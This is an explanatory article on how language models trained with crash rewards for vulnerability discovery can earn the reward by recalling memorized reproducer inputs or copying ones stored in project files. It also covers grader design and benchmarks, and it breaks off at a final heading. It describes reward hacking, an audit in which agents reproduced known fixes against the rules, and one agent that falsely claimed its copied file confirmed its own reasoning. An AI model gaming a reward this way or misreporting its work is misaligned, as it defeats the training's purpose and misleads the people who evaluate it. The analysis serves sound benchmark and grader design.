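# Leaked and memorized crash inputs in training models to find software vulnerabilities

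## Crash rewards and reproducer inputs

A crash reward is a training signal for language models that look for security bugs in software. The model writes an input, such as a malformed image file, and a grader runs a program on it. The model earns the reward if the program crashes with a memory error. A machine can check for this automatically and with little computation, while a model's own claim of success is weak evidence. In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026), chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd, reports that models readily claim a successful hack without demonstrating one.

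A *reproducer* is an input that triggers a known bug in a program. Papers also call it a proof of concept (PoC) or a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Public bug trackers hold thousands of reproducers, and some projects keep copies among their own test files. A model can therefore earn a crash reward without finding a bug itself, by writing out a reproducer it saw in earlier training or copying one from the files it is given.

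### From an input to a reward

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a benchmark of the same name, uses an old bug in GraphicsMagick, an open-source image-processing suite, as a worked example. GraphicsMagick reads files in MNG, an animated-image format made of labelled chunks. Its code for the LOOP chunk read five bytes without checking that the chunk held that many.

Testing that code automatically requires a *harness*, a small program that feeds a file of raw bytes into the image decoder. The compiler builds the harness and decoder with a *sanitizer*, which adds checks around memory operations. Reading a few bytes too far often does no visible damage, so an ordinary build may keep running, but a build with the sanitizer stops and prints a crash report. The report gives the type of error, here a heap-buffer-overflow (an access outside a reserved block of memory),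 and the stack trace, which lists the functions active when the error occurred. The known reproducer for this bug is 17 bytes long: the eight-byte MNG signature, a length field with the value one, the letters LOOP, and a single byte of content.

The *crash oracle* is the grader that runs a submitted input and decides whether to reward it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes one in which a server copies the input into a fresh container (an isolated copy of the program and everything it needs) with networking off, a memory limit and a timeout. A sanitizer report, a segmentation fault or an abort counts as a crash. A run that only times out or leaks memory gets no reward. To tell crashes apart, the server strips library code and memory addresses from each stack trace, then reduces the crash to a *crash signature* made up of the sanitizer, the crash type and the top three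 remaining functions.

Reinforcement learning uses the oracle's result to update the model. An *environment* consists of the code, the tools the model may use and the grader. A *rollout* is one attempt at an environment, from first action to reward. In a common scheme, the training software runs a group of rollouts on the same environment, gives each a reward *R* of 1 or 0, and subtracts the group's average from each reward. If 4 of 16 rollouts crash the program, each of those four scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each of the others scores −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in rollouts with positive scores more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model family from Xiaomi, describes such a run with 16 rollouts per task, in which cybersecurity tasks made up 4% of the mix. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls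 training on automatically checkable outcomes the dominant recipe for this stage of training, and adds that a model can learn to obtain the checker's verdict without solving the task as intended.

### How a reproducer becomes public

Most of the bugs in these environments come from *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and waiting for a crash. According to *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), modern fuzzers are effective because they favour inputs that reach code no earlier input has reached. A fuzzer usually starts from a *seed corpus*, a set of sample inputs that often ships with the project. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, since 2016. Wang and colleagues report that it has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects.

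OSS-Fuzz issue 42508698, a bug in the image suite ImageMagick, went through the usual stages. According to Google's *Architecture* page for OSS-Fuzz, a maintainer or volunteer first writes the harness, then the service builds the project and a system named ClusterFuzz fuzzes it. Once an input crashes the program, ClusterFuzz can shrink the input, search for the range of versions in which the bug first appeared, and test later versions to see whether the crash persists. It also files the bug report automatically.

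OSS-Fuzz bug reports follow a template. Issue 58745, filed against the compiler project LLVM, lists the harness, the crash type (one byte written outside a heap block), the top three functions on the stack and the range of versions in which the bug was introduced. It also includes a download link for the reproducer.

In the ImageMagick case, the maintainers committed a fix the next day. OSS-Fuzz normally reruns the reproducer on each daily build and marks the bug as fixed once the crash stops, so it identifies the day of a fix more reliably than the commit (a recorded change to the code) that made it. For this bug, it pointed to a commit that only edited the ChangeLog file. For *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) had to search 14 commits touching 83 files for the actual fix.

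Finally, the issue becomes public after the fix or 90 days after the report, whichever is earlier. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the developers have already scheduled a patch. Anyone can then read the report and download the reproducer, including people who collect web pages for training data. Mei and colleagues found one case in which OSS-Fuzz mistook a README edit for the fix of a heap overflow, so the public issue pointed to a working reproducer for a bug that stayed open for nearly two years.

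### ARVO and CyberGym

A bug report from 2018 is of little use for training if nobody can still build the program. Builds can break when dependencies change or download links stop working. When Mei and colleagues tried 100 random OSS-Fuzz bugs, Google's tool reproduced 37 of them. Their system, ARVO, reproduced 81, mainly because it also restores the versions of each project's dependencies from that time. The ARVO dataset holds 6,138 bugs from 311 projects. Each bug comes with two containers, one for the vulnerable version and one for the fixed version, and a single command replays the crash. ARVO keeps a bug only if the reproducer crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

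CyberGym turns such packages into tasks. It has 1,507 of them from 188 projects, 1,368 taken from ARVO and 139 from newer OSS-Fuzz bugs. For each task Wang and colleagues located the commit that fixed the bug and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its message as a short description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. The agent (the model together with its tools) must then write an input that triggers the bug, in a codebase with a median of about 387,000 lines. It can submit attempts to the vulnerable program and read the output. Four levels set how much help it gets, and the same agent and model did steadily better with more:

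| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vulnerable source code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | All of level 1, plus the stack trace from the known reproducer | 13.1% |
| 3 | All of level 2, plus the patch and the fixed source code | 17.1% |

Those rates are old. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 passes 85.3% of the tasks at level 1.

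A pass in CyberGym takes more than a crash. The grader runs the input on both versions and applies a *differential check*, which *CyberFactory* (2026) writes as a formula. With *b*⁻ for the build before the patch and *b*⁺ for the build after it, an input *x* scores

V(*x*) = 1 if *x* crashes *b*⁻ and does not crash *b*⁺, and 0 otherwise.

The second condition exists because large C and C++ programs tend to have several bugs that an input could trigger. An input that triggers a bug other than the target will normally crash both builds and receive no reward.

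The differential check can accept wrong inputs and reject correct ones. Ding and Wu describe a task based on a bug in HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, which GLM-5.3 passed by crashing a different part of the font parser that the later version also fixed. The check can also reject a correct input when the patch is incomplete. *MiMo-V2.6* gives both errors as reasons to drop the check in training. Its oracle takes the crash type and the topmost project function from the known reproducer's sanitizer report and rewards only crashes that match both.

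### Reproducing one bug, finding any bug, finding them all

According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security vendor depthfirst, the industry still mostly publishes level 1 results, where the agent knows from the start what it is looking for. This task is called *reproduction*, and an 85% score on it does not mean that a model finds 85% of the bugs in a program. The reward is for triggering one described bug, so a leaked input helps only if it triggers that bug.

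A task that asks for *any* bug gives the model no description and rewards any crash. Brumley objects that a model can collect this reward repeatedly with the easiest flaw in the program. Leaks are also a bigger problem here than in reproduction, because every published reproducer that still works on that version of the program earns the reward. CyberGym's level 0 is in between, since the agent may look for any bug, but the differential check rewards only crashes that don't occur in the fixed version.

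Brumley prefers to have the model audit the whole program and report every bug it can find. The agent can submit any number of inputs and isn't told how many bugs there are, or whether there are any. The grader replays each input, uses stack traces to group those that expose the same flaw, and scores recall (the share of the known bugs that the agent found) and precision (the share of its submissions that are valid). New discoveries are added to the list of known bugs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) sets a similar task in 77 challenges from 43 projects, asking for inputs that crash in as many distinct places as possible. Counting distinct bugs stops an agent from gaining by resubmitting an easy one, but it doesn't address leaks, because a folder with ten old reproducers for ten different bugs would still count as ten discoveries.

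### What the oracle does not check

In all three tasks, the grader scores an input by what happens when the program runs on it. The only variable in the formula for the differential check is the input, *x*, so the result doesn't depend on how the model obtained it.

The file itself also may not show whether an agent worked out the input or reproduced a known one. In the GraphicsMagick example, an agent running GPT-4.1 searched the source code for the LOOP chunk and looked at a sample MNG file from the project's tests to learn the format. It first submitted a chunk with no content, which did not crash the program, then added one zero byte, which did. The resulting 17-byte file differs from the known reproducer only in its last byte, which is 00 instead of 20.

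The differential check is much stricter than requiring only a crash, but it does not prevent copying. Before Wang and colleagues admit a bug to CyberGym, they run the known reproducer on both builds to confirm that it crashes the vulnerable build but not the patched one, and ARVO filters its bugs in the same way. The known reproducer is therefore the one input certain to pass. The rule in *MiMo-V2.6* has the same gap, because it requires a crash of the same type and at the same location as the known reproducer's.

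Stricter grading can even favour a copied reproducer. Ding and Wu checked whether GLM-5.3's 1,286 passing inputs had each triggered the intended bug. They judged that 89 had triggered something else and that 10 lacked sufficient evidence, which lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Their procedure immediately accepts an input if its crash signature is identical to that of the reference crash. A copied reproducer would therefore pass, while the HarfBuzz input no longer passes, although it exposed a real flaw.

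A model can obtain a known reproducer in two ways, which earn the same reward but otherwise have little in common. In *training recall*, the model reproduces the input, or a decisive part of it, from memory because the bug report or the file was in its earlier training data. The environment itself contains nothing suspicious. Inspect Evals' public reimplementation of the *CyberGym* benchmark runs the agent without internet access, but this does not affect what the model already remembers. One piece of evidence on how often recall happens is that Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in success between bugs disclosed before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

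The other way is a *stored copy*, a working reproducer among the files the model can read during the task. It may be in the seed corpus or in a regression test, which developers keep after a fix to check that the bug has not come back. The person who built the container may also have left a copy in it by accident. The model can find the reproducer by listing the files and trying each one, even if it has not memorized the bug.

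A builder has to guard against both memorized and stored crash inputs. Using only bugs disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff prevents recall, but even a bug published last week doesn't test the model's ability to find vulnerabilities if its reproducer is in the seed corpus. If the builder deletes every stored reproducer but keeps older bugs, the model can still write out an input it memorized, such as a 17-byte one from 2019.

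## Recalling crashing inputs from training data

A model can only recall a reproducer that was in its training data in some form. Much of that data is text that AI companies collect from web pages and code repositories. They will usually collect an input that someone pasted into a bug report but miss one behind a download link. Outsiders can't look up which inputs a given model has seen, because the training corpora are undisclosed (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*).

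### Where reproducers are public

According to Google's *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues*, the reproducer on the OSS-Fuzz tracker is always a file to download. A text crawl of the issue page therefore gets a good description of the crash but not the bytes that cause it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, handles bugs found by its fuzzers the same way, and its *Reproducing libFuzzer and AFL crashes* directs developers to a download link in the bug description.

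Crashing inputs for JavaScript engines are more likely to be in training data, because they are themselves programs and developers often keep versions of them as tests. *When Flaws Cascade* (2026) studies 241 vulnerabilities in these engines and cites the regression tests for two of them, CVE-2019-5755 and CVE-2019-5782. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Both tests are JavaScript files in the public repository of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, so anyone who collects its source code for training also gets the tests as text.

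For the Linux kernel, the main source of crashing inputs is syzbot, Google's automated system for fuzzing the kernel. According to *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, it has reported more than 13,500 bugs to mailing lists since 2017. The sample report in Google's *Reproduce a bug with syzbot's downloadable assets* links to two reproducers, a C program and a list of kernel calls in the notation of syzkaller, the underlying fuzzer. Both are text, so a crawler that follows links can collect them. Google's *reporting kernel bugs* asks people who find kernel bugs themselves to write in plain text and include a reproducer, preferably as C source, so their emails may put the program directly into the mailing-list archive.

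A crashing input can include more than text. In the message *Help with syzbot reprodecers for bcachefs*, Overstreet (2024), the developer of a Linux filesystem, reports that running the C program alone did not seem to be enough to trigger the bug, because it also needed a disk image.

Security advisories leak fewer crashing inputs. Wang and colleagues note that CVE entries often contain only a description, and Nong and colleagues cite an estimate that 78.9% of CVEs have no public reproducer. Whether an issue thread includes the input as text depends on the input's format. A user can paste an SQL query into a comment but has to attach a broken font as a file. Released datasets collect many reproducers in one place, though usually not as web text. ARVO packages them in containers, as does *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 344 bugs in two JavaScript engines and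 the Linux kernel.

### How much the model remembers

A model can recall a bug in varying detail. For the GraphicsMagick bug from the previous section, it might recall the 17 bytes of the reproducer, or only that an MNG file with a LOOP chunk shorter than five bytes triggers the bug. It might recall even less, such as that the function ReadMNGImage had a memory error, or just that GraphicsMagick once had bugs in its image readers.

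How much a partial memory helps depends on what the task already provides. At CyberGym's level 1, the description often names the vulnerable function, so remembering the function adds little. At level 0, a model that remembers the description is effectively working at level 1, where GPT-4.1 succeeded more than twice as often. Remembering the stack trace from the issue page would help further. Training on a crawl of the tracker can therefore help a model even if the crawl misses every reproducer file.

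Models can often identify a known bug. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), ChatGPT gave the right CVE number for 94 of 100 real advisories. But triggering a bug takes much more than recognizing it. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark built from bugs that earned their finders bounties, searched the logs of its detection task and found 192 runs in which the model mentioned a CVE. The model named the right CVE in 49 of them, but only 3 of those 49 succeeded. All three involved the same bug in curl, a file-transfer tool, and the report title given to the agent included the CVE number.

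*MobileCybench* (2026) found something similar when it audited 124 successful attacks on mobile apps and the services behind them. In six of the transcripts, the model named a specific CVE or advisory. In two of these, both from attacks on the bookmarking service wallabag, it remembered old wallabag CVEs but exploited an unrelated flaw. Counting CVE mentions would overstate recall in such runs and miss any in which the model remembers an input without saying where it came from.

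### Why short text is easier to recall

A language model learns to predict each token (a short piece of text) from the ones before it. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) studies how models memorize passwords and access keys that developers accidentally publish, and the same mathematics applies to a crash input. If *c* is the surrounding context and *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ are the tokens of the string, the probability that the model writes out the whole string is

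P(*s* | *c*) = p(*s*₁ | *c*) × p(*s*₂ | *c*, *s*₁) × … × p(*s*ₘ | *c*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ₋₁).

Each extra token gives the model another chance to make an error. If a model has memorized an input well enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.99, and each token is one byte, it will reproduce a 17-byte file correctly 84% of the time, a 259-byte file 7% of the time, and a 1,000-byte file about 0.004% of the time. Real models don't have a constant error rate, but long files are clearly harder to reproduce.

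*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* also notes that models reproduce duplicated strings far more often than unique ones, and that they can memorize even a random-looking key if it recurs across repositories or appears beside distinctive text. A JavaScript regression test can meet both conditions, because every copy of the repository contains the file and a CVE or issue number may appear next to it. An OSS-Fuzz reproducer, however, may exist at only one download address.

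The content of a crashing input also affects how well a model can recall it. Much of a long reproducer from a fuzzer may follow no pattern, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that models reproduce more random training text less accurately, as measured by the number of edits needed to restore the original. Code in JavaScript, SQL or C is much more predictable. It also tolerates mistakes better, since a crashing script will normally still crash if the model renames the variables.

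Finally, a model trained on text may never have seen the bytes of a binary file. It could have learned them from a hex dump or a script that writes the file, but only if somebody posted one. Together, these reasons suggest that recall should be a bigger problem for JavaScript engines, databases and the kernel than for the image, font and video parsers that make up much of OSS-Fuzz. This is an inference from how memorization generally works, and it could be tested directly by asking models to write out known reproducers of each kind from memory.

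### CyberGym results by reproducer length

CyberGym does at least have success rates by length. The median reproducer in the benchmark is 259 bytes long and the largest is 1,048,576 bytes, or 1 MB. Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the size of the known reproducer and compared two models from 2025:

| Length of known reproducer (bytes) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 43.5% | 55.3% |
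| 10 to 99 | 11.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 to 999 | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 and over | 2.7% | 12.3% |

The high success rate on inputs under 10 bytes and the steep drop after that are consistent with memorization, but also with short inputs being easier to find. Short inputs are the easiest to remember. But if a few bytes can crash a program, the agent also has few possibilities to consider and little file format to get right. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to this difference in difficulty, because a longer reproducer usually means that the program has more complicated parsing code, which makes it harder to build an input that reaches the bug.

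Above 100 bytes, the success rates in the table mostly level off, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well on reproducers over 100,000 bytes as on those a tenth of that size. The model is very unlikely to have memorized files that long. However, the table groups tasks by the length of the *known* reproducer, and the agent can submit something much shorter, since only a few bytes of a fuzzer's 200 KB file may matter. The successes on long files therefore suggest that the models can build working inputs, perhaps with help from a remembered recipe, but they don't show how the models solved the shortest tasks. Finding that out would require comparing bugs with reproducers of similar length from before and after the knowledge cutoff.

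### Tests of verbatim recall

Most papers on the subject only mention recall as a risk. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), for example, warns that its agents may have used memorized exploit patterns, but doesn't measure how often. Nong and colleagues checked 90 vulnerability datasets for leakage between training and test data and found that 49 did not address it.

The most direct test uses capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles whose solution is a secret string called a flag. *Reveree* (2026) gave models only the description of each challenge, without the program or any tools, and asked for the flag. On picoCTF, a popular beginners' competition, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of challenges and got at least four consecutive characters right for 25.9%. GPT-5 had the same partial-match rate but produced no exact flags. On a second set of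 challenges, NYU-CTF, no model produced a complete flag, and partial-match rates were at most 3.3%.

A flag is a reasonable stand-in for a short reproducer, as a model can't easily derive either one without the program. The result shows that verbatim recall of security answers does happen, and that it varies a lot between sources. It doesn't give a rate for crash inputs, because flags are short text and picoCTF solutions appear in many online walkthroughs, while few people write walkthroughs for OSS-Fuzz bugs.

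*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a task closer to writing reproducers. Given only the public descriptions of 100 known web vulnerabilities, the models wrote working exploits for 8%. Some of these could be recall, though a good description may also be enough to work from. The failures suggest that the models mostly weren't recalling exploits, since 86.4% came from missing information, such as file paths on the server, that a memorized exploit would have included. Adding the code of the relevant function raised success to 54% for DeepSeek-R1 and 38% for GPT-4o, which also suggests that the models mostly had to work the exploits out.

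Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, looked for recall in transcripts of agents attacking 41 known V8 bugs. The more successful agents read the patch, identified what it changed and built an exploit around it, using techniques from their training data much as a human researcher would. Lee and Brumley did not see agents copying exploits, but say they have not ruled out memorization. They add that their grader doesn't reward memorization, because it randomizes memory addresses and secret values in each round. This is true for the advanced stages of an exploit, but the crash stage relies on a differential check, which a memorized reproducer would still pass.

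Studies of security patches have also found little copying. In *AgenticRepair* (2026), none of 298 generated patches matched the developers' patch exactly, and the average overlap in changed lines was about 12%. *VulKey* (2026) used StarCoder, an open model with a searchable training set, and found that 13 of 435 test samples overlapped with that set. The system correctly repaired only two of the 13. A few patches could still have been copied despite the low average overlap in *AgenticRepair*, and StarCoder is much weaker than current models. The largest audit of recent models had a very different result.

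### The Endor Labs audit

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs a public ranking of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 initially ranked above all previous entries. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes what the company found when it looked more closely at how the agents had solved the tasks.

The ranking uses SusVibes, a benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). In each task, an agent must add a feature to an existing project. A human developer's original version of the feature had a security flaw that a later commit fixed. The task description doesn't mention the flaw, and separate tests check whether the agent's version works and whether it is secure. Endor Labs told the agents that their solution must be "based entirely on your own reasoning and understanding of the codebase". It banned looking for fixes in the git history, searching the web for the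 project's code, fetching from remote repositories, and recovering an existing fix in any other way.

The last rule also covers memory, although it's unclear how a model could follow it. An agent can avoid running a git command, but it may not be able to tell whether a line of code it writes is recalled from training data.

The reviewers didn't count a similar one-line fix as recall, because two competent programmers may well write the same line. They looked for details that an agent could hardly have come up with independently:

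- long comments copied word for word from the real fix, occasionally with their typos
- unusual phrasing and exact configuration names
- CVE numbers that appeared in the real fix but not in the task

In a task from Plone, a content management system, the agent's patch had the same security-related imports and the same lists of allowed and blocked file types as the official fix. It also had the same comment, which begins "You can control which mimetypes may be shown inline". None of this was in the task description.

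The audit confirmed 182 cases of cheating and classed 137 of them (75%) as training recall. In another six, the agent found a fixed copy of the code in its workspace. The remaining cases came from git history or the web, and most of these involved two older configurations, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and with Opus 4.6. The routes aren't independent, because an agent that finds the fix in the git history doesn't need to recall it. Blocking access to the git history may therefore increase recall.

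For the four newly tested combinations, the scores changed as follows:

| Agent and model | Feature works, before and after | Feature is secure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5% → 79.3% | 16.9% → 17.9% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3% → 75.4% | 16.3% → 14.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% → 73.7% | 23.5% → 14.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 20.7% |

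Among the older entries, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 11.2 points on working features and 4.5 on secure ones. Cursor with GPT-5.5 kept first place for security, and its score rose from 23.5% to 24.0%. A rise was possible because Endor Labs had also corrected its security scoring, which previously counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed. The score changes therefore do not measure recall alone, though Compagna attributes most of the change to cheating that the earlier checks missed.

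The Endor Labs audit calls for caution mainly because it concerns patches rather than crash inputs. A security fix stays in every later release of a project, so a model may see it in many copies, while the reproducer for the same bug may be in one file on a tracker. The 75% also describes confirmed cheating cases, not all attempts, and doesn't estimate how often models recall reproducers. Endor Labs gives no error rate for its classification of recall, and it is a vendor with an interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking.

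Signs of recall such as comments, typos and configuration names don't carry over well to crashing inputs either. A JavaScript reproducer might contain some, but with a binary one, such as a 17-byte image file, the reviewer would have only the bytes, which an agent could also have worked out without recalling them.

A model's own account is not a reliable test of whether it memorized an answer. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter false alarms from security scanners, searched 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "memorized" and found no admission of having seen the benchmark before. But in one of Endor Labs' workspace cases, an agent copied a fixed file character for character and then wrote that the file confirmed its independent reasoning, although the transcript contained no such reasoning.

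### Whether recall should count as skill

Compagna concedes that relying on remembered knowledge is not necessarily wrong in ordinary software work, because human developers also draw on what they have seen before. Security experts legitimately do the same. For example, one who has studied a hundred image parsers knows to check whether the code uses a length field without validating it. Remembering a specific bug can also help, because a function that was once vulnerable is worth checking again in case the fix was incomplete. Wang and colleagues found 18 such incomplete fixes while running CyberGym.

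A crash reward is meant to train models to find unreported bugs, which have no published reproducer to remember. Knowing that parsers often use length fields without checking them helps a model find bugs in a new program. The 17 bytes that crash one old version of GraphicsMagick are useful only for that version, and anyone who needs them can download them. There is no good reason to reward a model for writing them out from memory in an environment meant to train bug discovery.

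The harder case is a model that recalls only that ReadMNGImage once mishandled the LOOP chunk. It still has to read the code and build a valid file, which is good practice. The memory does little harm if the task is to reproduce a described bug, because the description would have contained the same information. But when the task is to find any bug in two million lines of code, the model skips the search, which is the part the builder most wanted it to learn.

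## Copying reproducers stored in the project's files

Finding a stored reproducer takes very little skill and doesn't require reading any of the code. A short script can run every file in the environment through the harness and submit any that cause a crash. Whether this works depends on which inputs the developers stored and when.

### How crashing inputs get into a repository

Some fixes include the crashing input as a regression test. For example, Chromium's *Fix cluster-fuzz found regression in d8 Workers*, a patch for V8, changes the source file d8.cc and adds the test regress-crbug-505778.js, named after the bug's number on the Chromium tracker.

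V8's tests can be very short. One from 2018 has two statements, which create an array with a single number and check whether it has a property named "undefined". A file from 2019 collects triggers for several bugs that fuzzers found, each under its bug number. Most of the triggers are ordinary function calls with numbers near the limit of a 32-bit integer. A test from 2015 looks like raw fuzzer output, with function names such as `__f_2`. A comment in it gives the random seed that makes the crash reliable.

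*V8 Regression Testing*, a set of instructions for AI agents that help develop V8, requires a working reproducer with every bug fix. It recommends writing the reproducer from scratch instead of trimming the fuzzer's script, and avoiding fuzzer-style names. A model gains just as much from copying a test written this way, but the test may share little text with the input on the bug tracker.

Other projects store the fuzzer's file as it is. HarfBuzz, for example, has a folder where normal test fonts such as Inconsolata-Regular sit beside three files whose names begin with "clusterfuzz-testcase-minimized" and four that begin with "crash-", the prefix that the fuzzer libFuzzer gives to crashing inputs. Another of HarfBuzz's ClusterFuzz files is only 1,384 bytes long, and the project's *Security Fuzzers* folder has one next to the source code of the harnesses. Exiv2, a library that reads image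 metadata, also keeps reproducers among its test images. CentOS's copy includes cve_2017_18005_reproducer.tiff in the same list as Reagan.jpg and Stonehenge.exv.

These names show where a file came from, but not whether it still crashes anything. In October 2018, HarfBuzz's developers added all the fonts that fuzzers had found, and four days later they added more with the comment "Fixed already but better to have anyway." Another commit message reads "Add more clusterfuzz tests I had lying around." In April 2023, a commit that fixed an OSS-Fuzz issue in HarfBuzz also changed the folder of fuzzing fonts, so the developers seem to have added the fix and its test file together.

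Developers also add crashing inputs to the seed corpus. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* recommends keeping the corpus under version control and regularly adding inputs that "(used to) trigger bugs" or that reach new code. It also recommends running the whole corpus as a regression test, so the same files often serve as both seeds and regression tests.

The build can then make a second copy of the reproducers. libzip's build script for OSS-Fuzz collects every zip file in the project's regression-test folder and packs them into a seed-corpus archive next to the harness. Gentoo's copy of the script for systemd, the Linux service manager, shows that it does the same with each of systemd's fuzzing folders. If a builder deleted the test folder after the build, the archive would remain and the model could unpack it.

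Developers also move inputs between repositories. In *Add oss-fuzz test cases as regression tests*, Janne Grunau put crashing inputs for the video decoder dav1d into a separate repository for test data. The image library libjpeg-turbo keeps its seed corpora in a separate repository, and some of those files come from old bug reports, according to Google's *[libjpeg-turbo] Use new fuzzers in project repo (#5537)*. Chromium's developers made a corpus for XML parsers from the test data of another project, libxml2, according to Chromium's *Seed Corpus* notes.

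### When a stored reproducer still works

Most of these files are harmless in an environment built from the right version of the code. Suppose that a file enters the repository at time *a*, the fix for its bug lands at time *f*, and the builder takes a snapshot of the repository at time *s*. The snapshot contains a working reproducer for that bug only if

*a* ≤ *s* < *f*.

No snapshot meets the condition if developers commit the test with the fix (*a* = *f*) or after it, as HarfBuzz's developers did in 2018 (*a* > *f*).

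Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used this order of events in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that gives an agent a reproducer to develop into a working attack. The original inputs for V8 bugs found by ClusterFuzz are private, so they took the test from each fix, ran it on the version just before the fix, and kept the bug only if the test triggered it. The V8 bugs that passed this check therefore have a working reproducer in the fixed version's test folder, which the version just before normally lacks.

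The simplest of several exceptions is a test that developers commit before the fix. A comment on the Tor Project's bug tracker recommends adding failing inputs to the corpus "once the bug is fixed". By contrast, Vitiate's *Corpus and Regression Testing*, a guide to a JavaScript fuzzing tool, advises users to commit crash artifacts because they are small and valuable. If a developer commits the artifact on the day of the crash, or commits a failing test first and the fix in the next commit, the version just before the fix already contains the crash input that the model is supposed to find.

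A bug can also come back after its test is in the repository. The test is meant to catch this, but it may miss a small memory error if the project runs its tests without a sanitizer. Even when OSS-Fuzz reruns the input, it typically detects the bug within 24 hours and is very unlikely to report it within three or four, according to the comment on Tor's tracker. An environment built from the new bug report would contain the old reproducer.

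Moving an old bug into a newer version of its project can create the same problem. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this, and also alters the surrounding code, so that agents cannot repeat a memorized patch. But the newer version may already include the regression test from the original fix, which may contain the reproducer. This does little harm in a patching benchmark, where the agent has to repair the bug instead of triggering it. In an environment that rewards crashes, the move could make a memorized patch useless but put the reproducer on disk.

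Even an incomplete fix normally stops the developer's test from crashing the program, so a model would have to alter the test to make it crash the program again. The unchanged file works only if the supposed fix did nothing for that input, as when OSS-Fuzz mistook a README edit for a repair. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models*, Nong and Cai (2026) found six patches that needed further repair, using reproducers they had generated for published vulnerabilities.

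Sometimes one input triggers two bugs. A program built with a sanitizer stops at the first memory error, so the second stays hidden. Once developers fix the first bug and store the input as a test, the program runs further on that input and may crash at the second bug. The test for the first bug then also reproduces the second, and it was in the repository before anyone reported the second bug.

The formula above also assumes that the code and the test files come from the same date, which isn't always true. A project may bundle an old copy of a library, while its corpus comes from a newer version of the library's tests. Corpora kept in separate repositories carry a similar risk. A builder who recreates a 2019 version of libjpeg-turbo but downloads the current seed corpus may get reproducers for bugs that developers have fixed since. ARVO restores dependencies from the time of the bug, which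 should help if the corpus is among them.

Finally, the builder may leave the reference reproducer in the container. Builders need it there at some point to confirm that the bug is real. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, for example, runs it three times inside each image before removing it. ARVO's containers need the reproducer to replay the crash, so an environment built directly on one would give the model the answer. Similarly, a few of Endor Labs' workspaces contained a fixed copy of the code.

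### Why rewarding any crash makes this worse

A grader that accepts any crash rewards the model in all of these cases. A differential check is more selective, because the stored input also has to stop crashing the program after the target's fix:

| Why the stored input still works | Does a differential check reward it? |
|---|---|
| Developers committed the test before the fix | Yes, if it belongs to the target bug |
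| An old bug came back | Only if the target's fix also repairs that bug |
| An earlier fix was incomplete | Only if the target's fix completes it |
| The input triggers a second bug | Only if the target's fix repairs the second bug |
| The test files are newer than the code | Only for inputs that belong to the target bug |
| The program bundles an old library | Usually not, because both builds contain the same library |
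| The builder left the reference reproducer behind | Yes |

The chance that copying succeeds also grows with the number of stored files. If a repository holds *n* old reproducers, and each has an independent probability *q* of crashing the snapshot for any reason, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical 50 files and a 2% chance for each, that is 64%. A low risk per file can therefore become a high overall risk when the model can try them all. A grader that accepts only crashes caused by one particular bug would reject most of these.

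*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* has one of the more permissive scoring rules. It keeps only the vulnerable build and counts any distinct crash outside the harness, including one in a library that the project depends on. Sheng and colleagues chose this rule because benchmarks with a predefined target can overlook real bugs. They remove the reference reproducer, the git history and the bug report from each image but leave the project's source code. Two of the 77 challenges use HarfBuzz, whose developers routinely store old fuzzer inputs with its source. Those files may not crash the chosen versions, but if one did, removing the reference reproducer would not be enough to prevent copying.

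*ExploitGym* requires agents to capture a secret by running unauthorized code in an old version of a program, and a separate check decides whether they used the intended bug. Across seven combinations of agent and model, 206 of the 575 captured secrets came from an unintended path. Wang, Schiller and colleagues mostly saw agents discover a more useful flaw near the intended one, which takes real skill and isn't copying. But a grader that checked only the result would have rewarded all 575 equally, and it would also reward a crash produced with an old test file.

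### How common stored reproducers are

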